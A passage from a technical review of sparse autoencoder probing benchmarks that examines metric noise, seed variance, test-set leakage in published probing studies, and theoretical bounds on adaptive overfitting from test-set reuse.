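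This may be why dictionary size hardly affects the average probing score. A larger dictionary would help with some concepts and hurt with others, and these effects would largely cancel out in the average. If so, choosing the size for a single task could matter more than the averages suggest, as choosing the layer does.

Feature absorption is a related problem caused by rewarding sparsity. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with a latent for each would have both active on a text about pigs. But if the pig latent includes the mammal direction, the mammal latent can stay off. The reconstruction is just as good and L0 is lower, so training favours this. The mammal latent then represents "mammals except pigs", and a researcher who sees it active on cows, dogs and whales may not notice the exception.

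Karvonen and colleagues measure absorption with spelling tasks. They train an ordinary probe to recognise words that start with a given letter, then find the latent or latents that best match it. Where those latents fail to account for the probe's signal, the researchers calculate how much of it other latents supply. A latent for words starting with S might be active on 95% of such words and miss an arbitrary 5%. If half the words in a test set start with S, these misses alone would lower a one-latent probe's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

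Larger dictionaries have more room for specific latents that can absorb general ones, and a lower L0 increases the pressure to use fewer latents at once. Consistent with this, absorption got worse with dictionary size in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, and eased as L0 rose. A Matryoshka SAE has several nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the activations by itself. The smallest has too few latents to give every animal its own, so it has to keep the general ones.

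Karvonen and colleagues suspect that splitting also explains why SCR got worse as dictionaries grew. They tested whether the drop came instead from deleting a fixed number of latents, which is a smaller share of a larger dictionary. When they varied that number from 5 to 500, most designs still did worse at the larger size.

### Checkpoint

Karvonen and colleagues compared checkpoints only for TopK and ReLU SAEs with 16,000 latents. Many metrics improved most in the first 50 million of the 500 million training tokens and only slowly afterwards. The researchers caution that larger dictionaries may need more training and that a small gain in score can still reflect a real improvement in the latents.

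If scores barely change after the first tenth of training, choosing among late checkpoints by test score mostly selects for noise. If ten late checkpoints were equally good and had independent errors, the highest score would be about 1.5 standard deviations above their shared true score. Nearby checkpoints share most of their weights, so their errors are probably correlated and the real excess is probably smaller.

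Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, followed training more closely, using 28 checkpoints for each of four SAEs trained on 1.5 billion tokens. Two were BatchTopK SAEs and two were Matryoshka SAEs, with an average of either 50 or 100 latents active per token. Chanin deliberately made the four very different because a benchmark that can't separate them is unlikely to separate more similar SAEs.

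For each metric, Chanin divided the spread between the four SAEs' average scores by the checkpoint-to-checkpoint jitter left after removing each SAE's overall trend. A ratio of 1 means the SAEs differ by no more than the jitter. SAEBench now has two versions of sparse probing, the original with five datasets and a newer one with the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. The ratio was between 5.4 and 6.6 for the newer version. For the original, it was 4.2 with one latent and 2.8 with ten. Reconstruction error had a ratio of 14.2, well above any task-based metric, while automated interpretability had a ratio of 1.8.

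Both probing metrics rose throughout training, as they should. But TPP and SCR scores fell during training for all four SAEs when 500 latents were deleted, so a researcher who used these scores to choose a checkpoint would keep one of the earliest. A metric with little noise can therefore still lead to a bad checkpoint.

### Scoring one SAE five times

Chanin also measured how much scores vary because of the benchmark itself, by running each SAEBench metric five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. The SAE was from Gemma Scope, with 65,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

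If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of s√2. Five scores give only a rough estimate of the true noise, so Chanin uses a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, whose 95% cut-off is 2.78. The smallest reliable difference between two SAEs, each scored once, is then

2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

| Metric | Average score | s | Smallest reliable difference |
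|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Probing, 113 datasets, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Probing, 5 datasets, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Probing, 5 datasets, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

Most of the probing thresholds are small enough to be useful, except the one for one-latent probing on five datasets, which was the main probing result in SAEBench. That threshold is a gap of 3.5 points, and the scores span only a narrow range. For TPP with 50 latents deleted, the threshold is nearly as large as the score. Chanin found the same general pattern on three other SAEs, though the noise differed by up to a factor of two.

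These thresholds apply to two SAEs that the researcher picked before seeing any scores, and are too low for comparing the best and worst of a large search. Among 50 identical SAEs, each scored once with independent noise, the highest and lowest scores would be 4.5 standard deviations apart on average, more than the 3.93 the formula requires.

Chanin's repeated runs include SAEs with two dictionary sizes on the same layer. On the five datasets, the SAE with 16,000 latents averaged 0.756 with one latent, against 0.722 for the one with 65,000. With five latents, the averages were 0.871 and 0.852. These gaps are too large to be measurement noise, since averaging five runs of each SAE lowers the threshold to about 1.5 s. But on the 113 datasets, the two SAEs tied at 0.763 with one latent, and the smaller one led by only 0.006 with five. Rerunning the benchmark with new seeds can't show that the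 3.4-point advantage depends on the choice of datasets, because every run uses the same ones.

The low thresholds for the 113-dataset metric also depend on averaging. If the errors on different datasets are independent, an s of 0.001 for the average corresponds to about 0.011 for a single dataset. A researcher probing for one concept would then need a difference of around 4 points to tell two SAEs apart. This estimate is rough because s is rounded and some tasks are surely noisier than others.

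A repeatable score could still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also tested the metrics on artificial activations with 16,384 known features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on them and checked whether those that recovered the features better also scored better. For probes for a single known feature, the rank correlation between feature recovery and probe accuracy was 0.70 with one latent and 0.76 with four. It fell to 0.49 with 16 latents, where almost every SAE was more than 99% accurate despite wide differences in feature recovery. Sparse probing therefore tracks SAE quality to some extent, but it stops separating good SAEs once the tasks become too easy.

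It also tests only the SAE's encoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder's directions so that they no longer matched the latents, the five-latent score on three datasets fell only from 0.858 to 0.857. An SAE with random weights and the same L0 still scored 0.744. A good SAE therefore beat a random one by about 11 points on these datasets, and the differences between trained SAEs have to fit within that gap.

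### Training again with another seed

Scoring the same SAE repeatedly doesn't show what would happen if it were retrained. Two runs that differ only in their seed can learn quite different dictionaries. Chanin cites Paulo and Belrose, who found that such runs shared only about 30% of their features.

To measure the effect on scores, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. The variants differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes each training step used, from one to four, a small design change of the kind researchers often want to test. Each of the 12 runs used 300 million tokens, and Chanin scored nine checkpoints per run after discarding the earliest ones. For each of 34 scores, Chanin then split the variance into differences between variants, between seeds of the same variant, and between checkpoints of the same run.

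| Metric | Variant | Seed | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| Probing, 113 datasets, k = 1 | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| Probing, 113 datasets, k = 5 | 25% | 9% | 66% |
| Probing, 113 datasets, k = 16 | 17% | 21% | 62% |
| Probing, 5 datasets, k = 5 | 9% | 64% | 26% |
| Probing, 5 datasets, k = 1 | 5% | 71% | 24% |

On the five datasets with one latent, retraining the same variant with a new seed changed accuracy far more than switching variants did. The 113-dataset metric was much less sensitive to the seed, probably because a dictionary that lacks a good latent for one task may have a better one for another, and these differences average out over many tasks. The checkpoint column includes some real improvement during training as well as jitter, so the variants' share looks smaller than it would among fully trained SAEs.

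Chanin simulated pure noise and found that the variant share exceeded 20% in fewer than one in a thousand simulations. The share exceeded 20% for only seven of the 34 actual scores. These were four measures tied to reconstruction, one score from a test of whether latents can change one fact without changing others, and the 113-dataset probing scores with one and five latents.

However, the simulation treats every checkpoint as independent, even though checkpoints from one run share a seed. A stricter check compares the variance between the variants' averages with the variance that seeds alone would produce, given three runs per variant. For the two 113-dataset scores, this ratio was roughly seven to ten, so there is still evidence of a real difference. For one-latent probing on five datasets, it was only about a fifth, which is no sign of a real difference. The test about changing facts looks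 less convincing by this standard, with a ratio of about three.

Chanin also recorded which variant won under each seed. On nine of the 34 scores, including one-latent probing on five datasets and the 113-dataset metric with 16 latents, the three seeds produced three different winners. A researcher who trained each variant once would have picked a winner on these scores that depended on the seed. Chanin points out that this count isn't strong evidence of noise by itself, because winners drawn at random would all differ 38% of the time, or on about 13 of the 34 scores.

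On another nine scores, the same variant was best under all three seeds, compared with about two expected by chance. Most of these scores measured reconstruction, but they included the 113-dataset metric with five latents, on which the variant with two nested sizes was best every time. The variant with one nested size consistently had the lowest reconstruction error. With a single latent, the best variant on the 113-dataset metric differed between seeds, even though this score had the largest real signal of any probing score. A metric can show that variants differ and still be too noisy to identify the best one from a single training run.

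Metrics also tend to give similar rankings only when the SAEs are very different. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 for the four deliberately different SAEs but 0.08 for the four similar variants. Even within probing on five datasets, the rankings from one latent and from ten had a correlation of −0.4.

These results come from one layer of one model, and three seeds give only a rough estimate of how much the seed matters. They are also averages over several tasks, which smooths out differences between seeds. On a single task, an SAE may score highest because its seed happened to produce one latent that suits the task. Its lead can be real, and would then hold up on new test examples, but it is weak evidence that the SAE's dictionary size or L0 is better, because another SAE trained with the same settings might not score as high.

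## How published probing studies chose their settings

A published SAE score may be almost unbiased or several points too high, depending on which data the researchers used to choose their settings, how many settings they tried, and how hard they searched for a good baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues provide the most instructive case because they studied the same question twice, reached opposite conclusions, and were open about most of their choices.

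### The 2024 post

Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, the lead authors, first reported on SAE probes in a 2024 LessWrong post, which came out of a two-week research sprint. They collected more than 60 yes-or-no tasks, trained probes on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with between 2 and 1,024 examples, and tested them on 300 other examples.

One research team properly tuned each probing method on validation data but used the test set for two other choices. For a range of dictionary sizes and L0 values, they counted how often the SAE probe beat the baselines on test AUC. The SAE with a million latents and an L0 of 193 won most often, so they used it in all their probing experiments. They also chose whichever of five baseline methods had the highest test AUC, and said openly that this was a way to "cheat" in favour of the baselines.

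These two leaks bias the comparison in opposite directions. The post used one SAE for all tasks and training sizes, so choosing it on the test set inflates its average score very little. The baseline was apparently chosen separately in each case, since the post mentions that logistic regression won only most of the time, so its inflation would remain in the average. That inflation can't have been large either, because there were only five methods and one was usually ahead, but it worked against SAEs. Choosing on the test set therefore doesn't explain why the post's results favoured SAEs.

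In the post, SAE probes beat the best baseline in 27% of cases, and in 35% of cases with fewer than 34 training examples. From this and some experiments with wrong labels, Subhash and Josh concluded that SAE probes are "a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit". But a practitioner benefits from those wins only by knowing in advance where they will occur. Counting the wins and ignoring the losses amounts to picking the better method in each case by its test score. A win rate of 27% is also possible even if the SAE probe is never truly better, because two equally good probes would each win about half of their comparisons by luck, leaving ties aside.

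### The quiver of arrows

The paper that followed in February 2025 has 113 tasks and a rule designed to avoid this problem. Kantamneni and colleagues call it the "quiver of arrows". The quiver is the set of probing methods a practitioner has, and each method is an arrow. For a set of methods P and a task t, the rule can be written as

p*(P, t) = the method in P with the highest validation AUC on t

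Q(P, t) = the test AUC of p*(P, t) on t

Δ(t) = Q(B ∪ S, t) − Q(B, t)

where B is the set of baselines and S the set of SAE probes. Δ(t) is the change in test AUC when a practitioner who already has the baselines gains access to SAE probes and still has to choose by validation score.

Suppose logistic regression has a validation AUC of 0.91 and a test AUC of 0.90 on some task, while an SAE probe has 0.92 and 0.89. A practitioner without SAEs uses logistic regression and gets a test AUC of 0.90. If the SAE probe is also available, the practitioner switches to it because its validation AUC is higher and gets 0.89, so Δ is −0.01. If the SAE probe's validation AUC had been 0.90, the practitioner would have stayed with logistic regression, and Δ would be zero regardless of the SAE probe's test AUC.

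The five baselines were logistic regression, logistic regression on the activations' principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Each had ten possible settings. The six SAE probes covered three dictionary sizes and two values of k, and each was a logistic regression with ten possible penalty strengths. The baselines therefore had 50 settings in total and the SAE probes had 60, which is fairly even.

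With 1,024 training examples, or as many as a task had, the rule picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test AUC fell slightly. AUC did not change on the other 99 tasks, so the whole decrease comes from those 14. On these tasks the SAE probes did at least as well as the baselines on validation data but worse on average on test data, as would be expected if chance often decided which probe scored higher in validation. A fifth of 1,024 examples is about 205, and a validation score from that few has a sampling error of around 2 points.

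Kantamneni and colleagues recognised that the rule might put SAEs at a disadvantage, because adding several SAE probes at once gives one of them more chances to score highest on validation data by chance. So they also compared the best SAE probe with the baseline on test AUC. The baseline was still ahead, so the negative result does not depend on the rule.

The average hides small gains, though. If SAE probes had improved those 14 tasks by one point each, the average over all 113 would have risen by only 0.12 points. So the result is good evidence against a general advantage for SAE probes, but much weaker evidence against an advantage on a few tasks.

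The paper also applied the rule in harder conditions, with 20 training set sizes from 2 to 1,024 and 19 ratios of positive to negative examples. SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions, although the rule chose them on up to 40 tasks. With very few training examples, many methods had a perfect validation AUC, and Kantamneni and colleagues broke these ties in favour of SAEs. This makes the rule choose SAE probes more often, but it lowers the result whenever the SAE probe is worse on test data than the baseline it ties with. Averaging the test scores of all tied methods would have been more neutral.

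### What the paper still chose on test data

The rule keeps the test set out of the choice between methods, but Kantamneni and colleagues had already used the test set to decide which SAE probes went into the quiver. Gemma Scope has around 35 SAEs for layer 20, with about five sparsity levels for each of seven dictionary sizes. The researchers trained probes on all the available SAEs with various values of k and compared their test AUC, averaged over all the tasks. A higher L0 and a larger k improved AUC, so they kept the SAE with the highest L0 at each of three sizes. They set k to 128 for performance and to 16 for probes that are easier to interpret and might overfit less.

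In an appendix, they call this "a slight leakage of test data". They defend it by saying that they relied on trends over many datasets, just as they might give a future practitioner rules of thumb.

The defence is convincing about the size of the leak. With one choice for all 113 tasks and an average of 1,945 test examples per task, the bias is probably about a tenth of a point or less. The paper also followed a trend in L0 instead of keeping the single best SAE, and it included three sizes, even though the smaller ones did slightly better, to rely on test data as little as possible. The comparison with rules of thumb is less convincing, because a practitioner would apply those rules to new tasks, whereas the paper applied them to the tasks they came from.

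Choosing L0 and k by test AUC leaks test data into the selection. This can only make SAE probes look better, yet they still did worse than the baselines. Choosing these settings without test data would have left SAE probes at least as far behind on average, so the leak strengthens the negative conclusion.

However, the researchers chose L0 and k with up to 1,024 training examples and then used the same values with as few as two. A lower L0 or a smaller k might have worked better with so few examples, and the baselines could adjust their own settings to the smaller training sets. Keeping the values fixed could have hurt SAE probes in the conditions where the researchers most expected them to help, though it isn't a leak.

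One experiment used an SAE that was chosen without looking at scores. The experiment tested how probes cope when the test data differs from the training data, using eight tasks with altered test examples, such as translated text or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. The SAE, with 131,000 latents and an L0 of 114, was chosen because the website Neuronpedia already had descriptions of its latents. Choosing an SAE this way avoids selection bias but doesn't ensure that it suits the tasks, and probes on this one often did worse than logistic regression.

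### One layer for every task

Kantamneni and colleagues ran their main experiments on layer 20 because the baselines did best there, which could have worked against SAEs. They don't say whether they compared layers on validation or test data, but the adjacent comparison of baseline methods uses test AUC, so the layer comparison may well have used it too. The 2024 post had already used layer 20 for everything, so the layer may have been chosen before this comparison was made.

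If they did use test data to choose the layer, luck is again a minor concern, because they made one choice for all tasks. The more serious problem is that a layer chosen for probes on raw activations may not be the best one for SAE probes. Unlike the choice of L0 and k, this choice favours raw-activation probes, which won, so it could in principle explain part of the result.

Some critics of the paper go further and argue that using any single layer for all tasks is unfair to SAEs. A model might represent a concept with a few clear features at layer 12 but only as many weak signals at layer 20. A probe on raw activations can still do well at layer 20 by adding up those signals, and some of the baselines can also combine them nonlinearly. A probe with 16 latents can't do this, so its performance suffers much more at the wrong layer. These critics would add every method to the quiver at each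 of several layers and choose among them by validation AUC.

The reply is that the objection is fair in principle and one fixed layer does favour ordinary probes somewhat, but a big effect would be surprising. Neither side had tested this. Odonnat and colleagues found that the best layer clearly depended on the type of task, which gives the critics some support. However, SAE probes with 128 latents also failed to beat the baselines, and a badly chosen layer should hurt them less than it hurts probes with 16.

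The paper's replication on Llama 3.1 8B doesn't settle the matter, because the researchers again chose the layer where baselines did best, which was layer 16 by a slim margin. They used a single SAE there, with 128,000 latents and an L0 of 55. SAE probes again showed no overall advantage, though they did clearly better on a few tasks.

The critics' proposal would be fair to both the SAE probes and the baselines, but it also has a drawback, which is that the choice would be noisier. With six SAE probes and five baselines at each of ten layers, the practitioner would have to choose among 110 candidates instead of 11, using about 205 validation examples. Testing three or four layers spread across the model would probably catch most of the real differences with fewer candidates.

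### Why the conclusion changed

The researchers changed much more than the selection rule between the two studies, so the results don't show that selection bias alone produced the SAEs' earlier advantage.

| | 2024 post | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | More than 60 | 113 |
| Test examples per task | 300 | 1,945 on average |
| SAEs in the main comparison | 1M latents, L0 193 | 16k, 131k and 1M latents, highest L0 of each |
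| Latents per probe | 100 | 16 or 128 |
| Penalty in the SAE probe | On squared weights (L2) | On absolute weights (L1) |
| Choice among baselines | By test AUC | By validation AUC |
| Main measure | How often the SAE probe wins | Change in average test AUC when SAE probes are added |

The experiments with wrong labels show that the rule can't be the whole explanation. Both studies flipped some of the training labels at random and compared one SAE probe with logistic regression. Neither used the quiver of arrows here, because wrong validation labels are a poor basis for choosing a probe. In 2024, Subhash and Josh reported that the SAE probe won on more than 40% of tasks when 30% of the labels were wrong, and on more than 60% at higher noise levels. In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues found no average advantage, and the SAE probe performed poorly as the noise increased. However, their SAE had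 16,000 latents instead of a million, and their probe used a different penalty.

The mix of tasks may also have mattered. In the post, the advantage under label noise was greatest on tasks that involve detecting a certain phrase in a text, such as "living room". A large SAE may well have a latent for exactly that phrase. The 2025 paper has 21 such tasks, less than a fifth of its total. If the post included all 21, they made up as much as a third of its tasks.

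The SAE that performed best in 2024 did not stand out in 2025 either. Subhash and Josh were a little surprised that the largest dictionary did best, because they expected feature splitting to hurt it on simple concepts. The largest dictionaries did not have this advantage on the larger set of tasks in 2025. Part of the original lead may have been luck, though the two studies measured success differently, so the second isn't a clean replication of the first.

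A stronger baseline made a large difference in another of the paper's experiments. The researchers took a random sample of 60 tasks and gave the SAE probe each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text (max-pooling) instead of its activation on the last token. Against a baseline that saw only the last token, the SAE's win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to, and used validation AUC to choose between the pooled and last-token versions of both the SAE probe and the baseline. The win rate fell to 8.7%. These percentages would fit one, nine and four wins out of 46 tasks, so they depend on few cases. Still, a researcher who had stopped at the weaker baseline would have reported a sizeable gain for SAEs, even without misusing the test set.

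The paper also compares eight SAE designs, and for this comparison the researchers did select on test data. They averaged each design's test AUC over the tasks at each L0 and reported the highest average, because results at a single L0 were noisy. Newer designs did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. If all the designs had about the same number of L0 values, taking the maximum would inflate their scores by similar amounts and have little effect on the ranking.

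### Comparisons from other research groups

Four other groups compared SAE probes with baselines in 2024 and 2025. In preliminary work at Anthropic, described in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (October 2024) found that SAE probes recognised harmful prompts about bioweapons about as well as probes on raw activations, and better on some test sets. Gallifant and colleagues reported a clearer advantage for SAEs in detecting toxic text and jailbreaks. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested GPT-4o at OpenAI and also found that SAE probes beat ordinary ones, provided they used max-pooling. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, published negative results on detecting harmful requests.

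| Study | Data used for choosing | Options on the SAE side | Options on the baseline side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Validation set for the penalty, evaluation sets for other comparisons | Penalty, pooling, SAE training text | Penalty, pooling |
| Gallifant and colleagues | Five-fold cross-validation, no separate set for choosing described | Layer, dictionary size, pooling, binarization | Best hidden-state result per task |
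| Tillman and Mossing | Not stated, only a training and a test set described | Penalty, number of latents, pooling | Penalty, layer, pooling |
| Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Validation set exists, but its role in choosing the layer is not stated | Several ways of retraining the SAE, L0, k from 1 to 50 | Layer, token position |

Bricken and colleagues used the middle layer for both methods and chose the penalty on a validation set, one of several sets of synthetic prompts. They compared all other settings on the evaluation sets. Max-pooling was best on the synthetic prompts and allowed SAE probes to beat raw activations on all of those sets. On prompts written by people, using only the last token was better. The update reports both versions, so readers can see that the SAE probes' advantage depends on which one is used. Quoting only the better version for each set would mean choosing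 the setting on test data.

The researchers also trained their SAE on extra biology text, an advantage the baseline could not have. This improved the SAE's results on every set except the one written by people. The extra training used no labels, but it did use knowledge of the task. On a set of prompts translated into other languages and encodings, a probe on an SAE whose training text was 90% biology had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. That result is fair for someone willing to train an SAE for each subject, but it is weaker evidence about SAEs that researchers download ready-made.

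Gallifant and colleagues did not tune sparsity by task accuracy. They always used the SAE with an L0 closest to 100, which requires no labels. They compared three layers, two dictionary sizes and three pooling methods, each with and without binarization (replacing every latent's activation with a one or a zero), for up to 36 combinations per model. They evaluated all of these with five-fold cross-validation and do not describe using separate data to choose the best. They then used the best configurations in experiments on multilingual toxicity, which was already one of the tasks in the first comparison.

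Selection also inflated the baseline they plotted, which averages the best hidden-state result for each task over three models, but there were more SAE options to choose from.

Gallifant and colleagues preferred probes that used all of the SAE's latents because these had the highest individual scores across languages and layers. But they report that probes using only the latents with the largest difference between classes had a higher average score and varied less. A method with more variable results will tend to have the highest peak even if it is no better on average, so peak scores are a poor reason to prefer it.

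Kantamneni and colleagues found that binarization made SAE probes worse in their pooled experiments. They also point out that Gallifant and colleagues compared pooled SAE probes only with baselines that read a single token. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a 2026 survey, warns against attributing the disagreement to pooling alone, because the two studies also differ in classifiers, selected features and baselines. It recommends a study that uses the same model, layer, data split, labels and tuning budget for both methods.

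Tillman and Mossing had one SAE, with 512,000 latents and 64 active per token, so they had no dictionary size or L0 to choose. They searched over the penalty strength, the number of latents in the probe and the layer. They split their data into 80% for training and 20% for testing, used the same test set throughout, and mention no validation set. They may have held out part of the training data without saying so. If they didn't, they used the same test passages (522 for harassment, for example) both to choose settings and to report results.

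Even then, the damage would probably be small. They chose one layer, three quarters of the way through the model, for all methods. They also fixed the number of latents at 1,000 for every dataset and found that performance was not very sensitive to this number. The layer comparison they show is for probes on raw activations, so if the choice of layer favoured either side, it more likely favoured the baseline.

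The Google DeepMind team put more search effort into the SAEs than into the baseline and still got a negative result. They used 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 test examples, and the test examples had different sources and jailbreaks from the training data. After disappointing results with the original Gemma Scope SAEs, they trained new ones on chat data and fine-tuned the old ones, in several variants, and tried two ways of picking latents. They report the best single-latent probe for each SAE, and they looked at the test set when comparing the variants. All of these choices should favour SAEs. Fine-tuning improved the SAEs, and the best single latent came close to an ordinary linear probe in some cases, but none of the variants matched it.

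Like Kantamneni and colleagues, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, in its chat version. They chose it because it gave the most reliable performance, but don't say on which data or for which method. While inspecting SAE latents, they noticed that only the harmless prompts contained questions, and they cleaned up this and other giveaways before training any probes. They note that an ordinary probe, their baseline, might otherwise have relied on these giveaways and done worse on the test set. The comparison therefore leaves out a benefit of the SAE, though the team thinks it could have found the giveaways in other ways with more time.

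### Papers from 2026

Some recent papers describe cleaner procedures. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which proposes another way of learning a dictionary and tests it on the 113 tasks, selects dictionary entries for its sparse probes using only the training split. This keeps test data from leaking into the probe, but the dictionary's hyperparameters are chosen separately, and that choice must also exclude test data.

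*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compares ordinary SAEs with a modified design on four text classification tasks, using probes with 1, 20 or 100 latents. The researchers chose among six penalty strengths by five-fold cross-validation, and they repeated the selection of latents within each fold so that the held-out examples could not influence the probe. They then refitted the chosen probe on the full training set and scored it on separate test data. They also trained five SAEs of each kind with different seeds and reported the average instead of the best, so that the comparison did not depend on a lucky seed.

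Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) still chose layers on test data in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, which used the 113 tasks to compare a model's own neurons with the latents of transcoders. They chose the penalty on a validation set, but for each task they reported the layer with the highest test AUC. Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers, so each score is the best of 34. Averaging over the tasks does not remove the resulting inflation, because they chose the layer separately for every task.

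With one neuron or latent per probe, average test AUC on that model was 0.877 for neurons and 0.849 for the transcoder. Neurons were ahead on all nine pairs of model and transcoder, by 2.8 to 7.0 points. The scores are likely too high, but the best layer was chosen from the same number of layers for both, so much of the inflation should cancel in the difference, and the ranking is probably right. The size of the lead is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives it as 1.1 points on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with at least 4.0 in the table of best layers.

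This study chose a layer for each task, as critics of using a single layer had asked. But it included no probe on the full raw activations, so it can't show whether SAE probes would catch up with ordinary ones if both could use a different layer for each task.

In a second experiment, on 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the layer for each phrase by validation AUC and reported test AUC separately. They could have done the same for the 113 tasks without more labels, because they had already set aside a fifth of each training set to choose the penalty.

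## What repeated, adaptive use of one test set can do in theory

The expected-maximum formula applies when the researcher fixes the list of configurations in advance. In many projects, the researcher instead looks at the first test scores, forms an idea about why some SAEs did better, and designs the next experiment around that idea. If these experiments all use the same test set, the errors can build up, which is known as adaptive overfitting. In the worst case, they grow much faster with the number of tests than the error from choosing from a fixed list.

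### A list fixed in advance

Take one probe that the researcher chose without using the test set. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that its accuracy on n test examples differs from its true accuracy by more than ε:

Pr(|test accuracy − true accuracy| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2ε²n)

The union bound extends this to K probes. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never larger than the sum of their separate probabilities. So the chance that any of the K scores is off by more than ε is at most 2K exp(−2ε²n). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

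ε = √(ln(2K/δ) / 2n)

With 300 test examples and δ = 0.05, ε is 7.8 points for one probe, 11.3 points for 50 and 12.8 points for 500. It grows slowly because K appears only inside a logarithm. The union bound doesn't need the errors to be independent, so it holds even though all the probes are tested on the same examples.

The 11.3-point bound is well above the 4.6 points expected for the best of 50 probes with independent errors, because it must hold 95% of the time, for errors in both directions and for probes of any accuracy. Its growth rate can't be improved, though. Blum and Hardt (2015) prove in *The Ladder* that, in the worst case, every method of estimating the best score has an error of at least order √(ln K / n), even for a fixed list.

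### High test scores from random guesses

Hoeffding's inequality treats the probe as fixed and the test examples as a random draw. Once a researcher has used test scores to design a probe, the probe depends on which examples happened to be in the test set, and the inequality no longer applies to it. Blum and Hardt demonstrate the danger with an attack that requires no knowledge of the task:

1. Submit K random labelings of the test examples, each made by flipping coins, and note their scores.
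2. Keep the labelings that score above one half.
3. For each example, take the majority vote of the kept labelings, and submit the result.

Suppose the true labels are coin flips too, so every classifier has a true accuracy of 50%. On 300 test examples, the score of a random labeling has a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Of 50 random labelings, about 25 score above 50%, and these average 52.3%. Each of the 25 is therefore right on any one test example with a probability of about 0.523, and their majority vote with a probability of about 0.59. The majority vote, which is the final submission, scores around 59% on the test set but would still be right only half the time on new examples.

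The code that Hardt (2017) published with *Climbing a shaky ladder* also uses the labelings that score below one half. It reverses their answers, which turns a score of 47% into 53%, so all 50 labelings can be used in the vote. This raises the final score to about 63%. When K is well below n, the gain from this version is roughly √(K/n)/π.

The table shows the approximate gain over 50% accuracy, in percentage points, with 300 test examples, for both versions and for simply reporting the best random labeling.

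| Random labelings | Best single labeling | Vote of those above one half | Vote with the others reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 50 | 6 | 9 | 13 |
| 300 | 8 | 21 | 29 |

The attack uses very little adaptivity. The random labelings don't depend on one another's scores, and only the final vote uses feedback, as Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) point out in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis*, measure adaptivity in rounds, the length of the longest chain of queries in which each query depends on the previous one's result. The worst-case error is of order √(ln K / n) for one round and √(K/n) for two or more.

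For K = 50 and n = 300, √(ln K / n) is about 11 percentage points and √(K/n) is about 41. These are upper bounds up to constant factors, not forecasts. Even the deliberate attack in the example above gained only 13 points. Ordinary SAE probes are also far from random labelings, since they learn from the same training data and agree on most examples. If the researcher already knows the answers to the easy examples, the attack can gain only on the hard ones. With 200 easy examples out of 300, the 13 points would shrink to about 7.

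Still, an honest researcher could do something similar by accident. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) likens the attack to the common practice of selectively ensembling models. Probing tasks are also easier to overfit than many benchmarks because they have only two possible answers, and Feldman and colleagues prove that overfitting gets harder as the number of classes grows. Their best attack on ImageNet, an image benchmark with 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images, gained about 3 points from 5,000 queries, compared with 32 points for √(K/n).

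### A stepwise search through SAE settings

A researcher could test all 50 SAEs from five layers, two dictionary sizes and five L0 values, then pick the best, which is a choice from a fixed list. The researcher could also search the same settings in steps, comparing the two sizes first, then trying the other four L0 values at the winning size, and finally the other four layers. This search tests only ten SAEs, but it is adaptive, because earlier results determine which SAEs the researcher tests later.

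However, the stepwise search is no riskier than the full sweep, because every SAE it could reach is on the list of 50 and the union bound covers the whole list. The researcher has to count all 50 SAEs that the search could have tested, not only the ten it did test. This argument requires each SAE's probe to be fitted without test data.

The formula is harder to apply when the researcher looks at the test scores and then redesigns the probe, perhaps by switching to max-pooling, dropping some latents or combining latents from two SAEs. Nobody listed the possible redesigns beforehand, so there is no obvious K to use. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) solves this by counting the possible sets of test results the researcher could have seen. It treats the researcher as having decided in advance how to react to each one. Each set of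 results then leads to one particular probe, so there are at most as many possible probes as sets of results, and the union bound can cover them all.

The table applies this to 50 tests on 300 examples, with the same 95% guarantee as before.

| What the researcher learns before choosing the probe | Possible probes | Ceiling on the error |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 50 listed SAEs scored highest | 50 | 11 points |
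| A yes or no from each test, with at most three yeses | 20,876 | 15 points |
| A yes or no from each test | 2⁵⁰ | 25 points |
| The exact accuracy from each test | 301⁵⁰ | 69 points |

Exact scores give so much information that the last ceiling is useless. Yes-or-no answers are much safer, especially when a yes is rare. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) builds on this idea for AI agents that repeatedly test changes to themselves on one benchmark. The agent learns only whether the test accepted a change, and the method divides its allowed error among all possible sequences of decisions.

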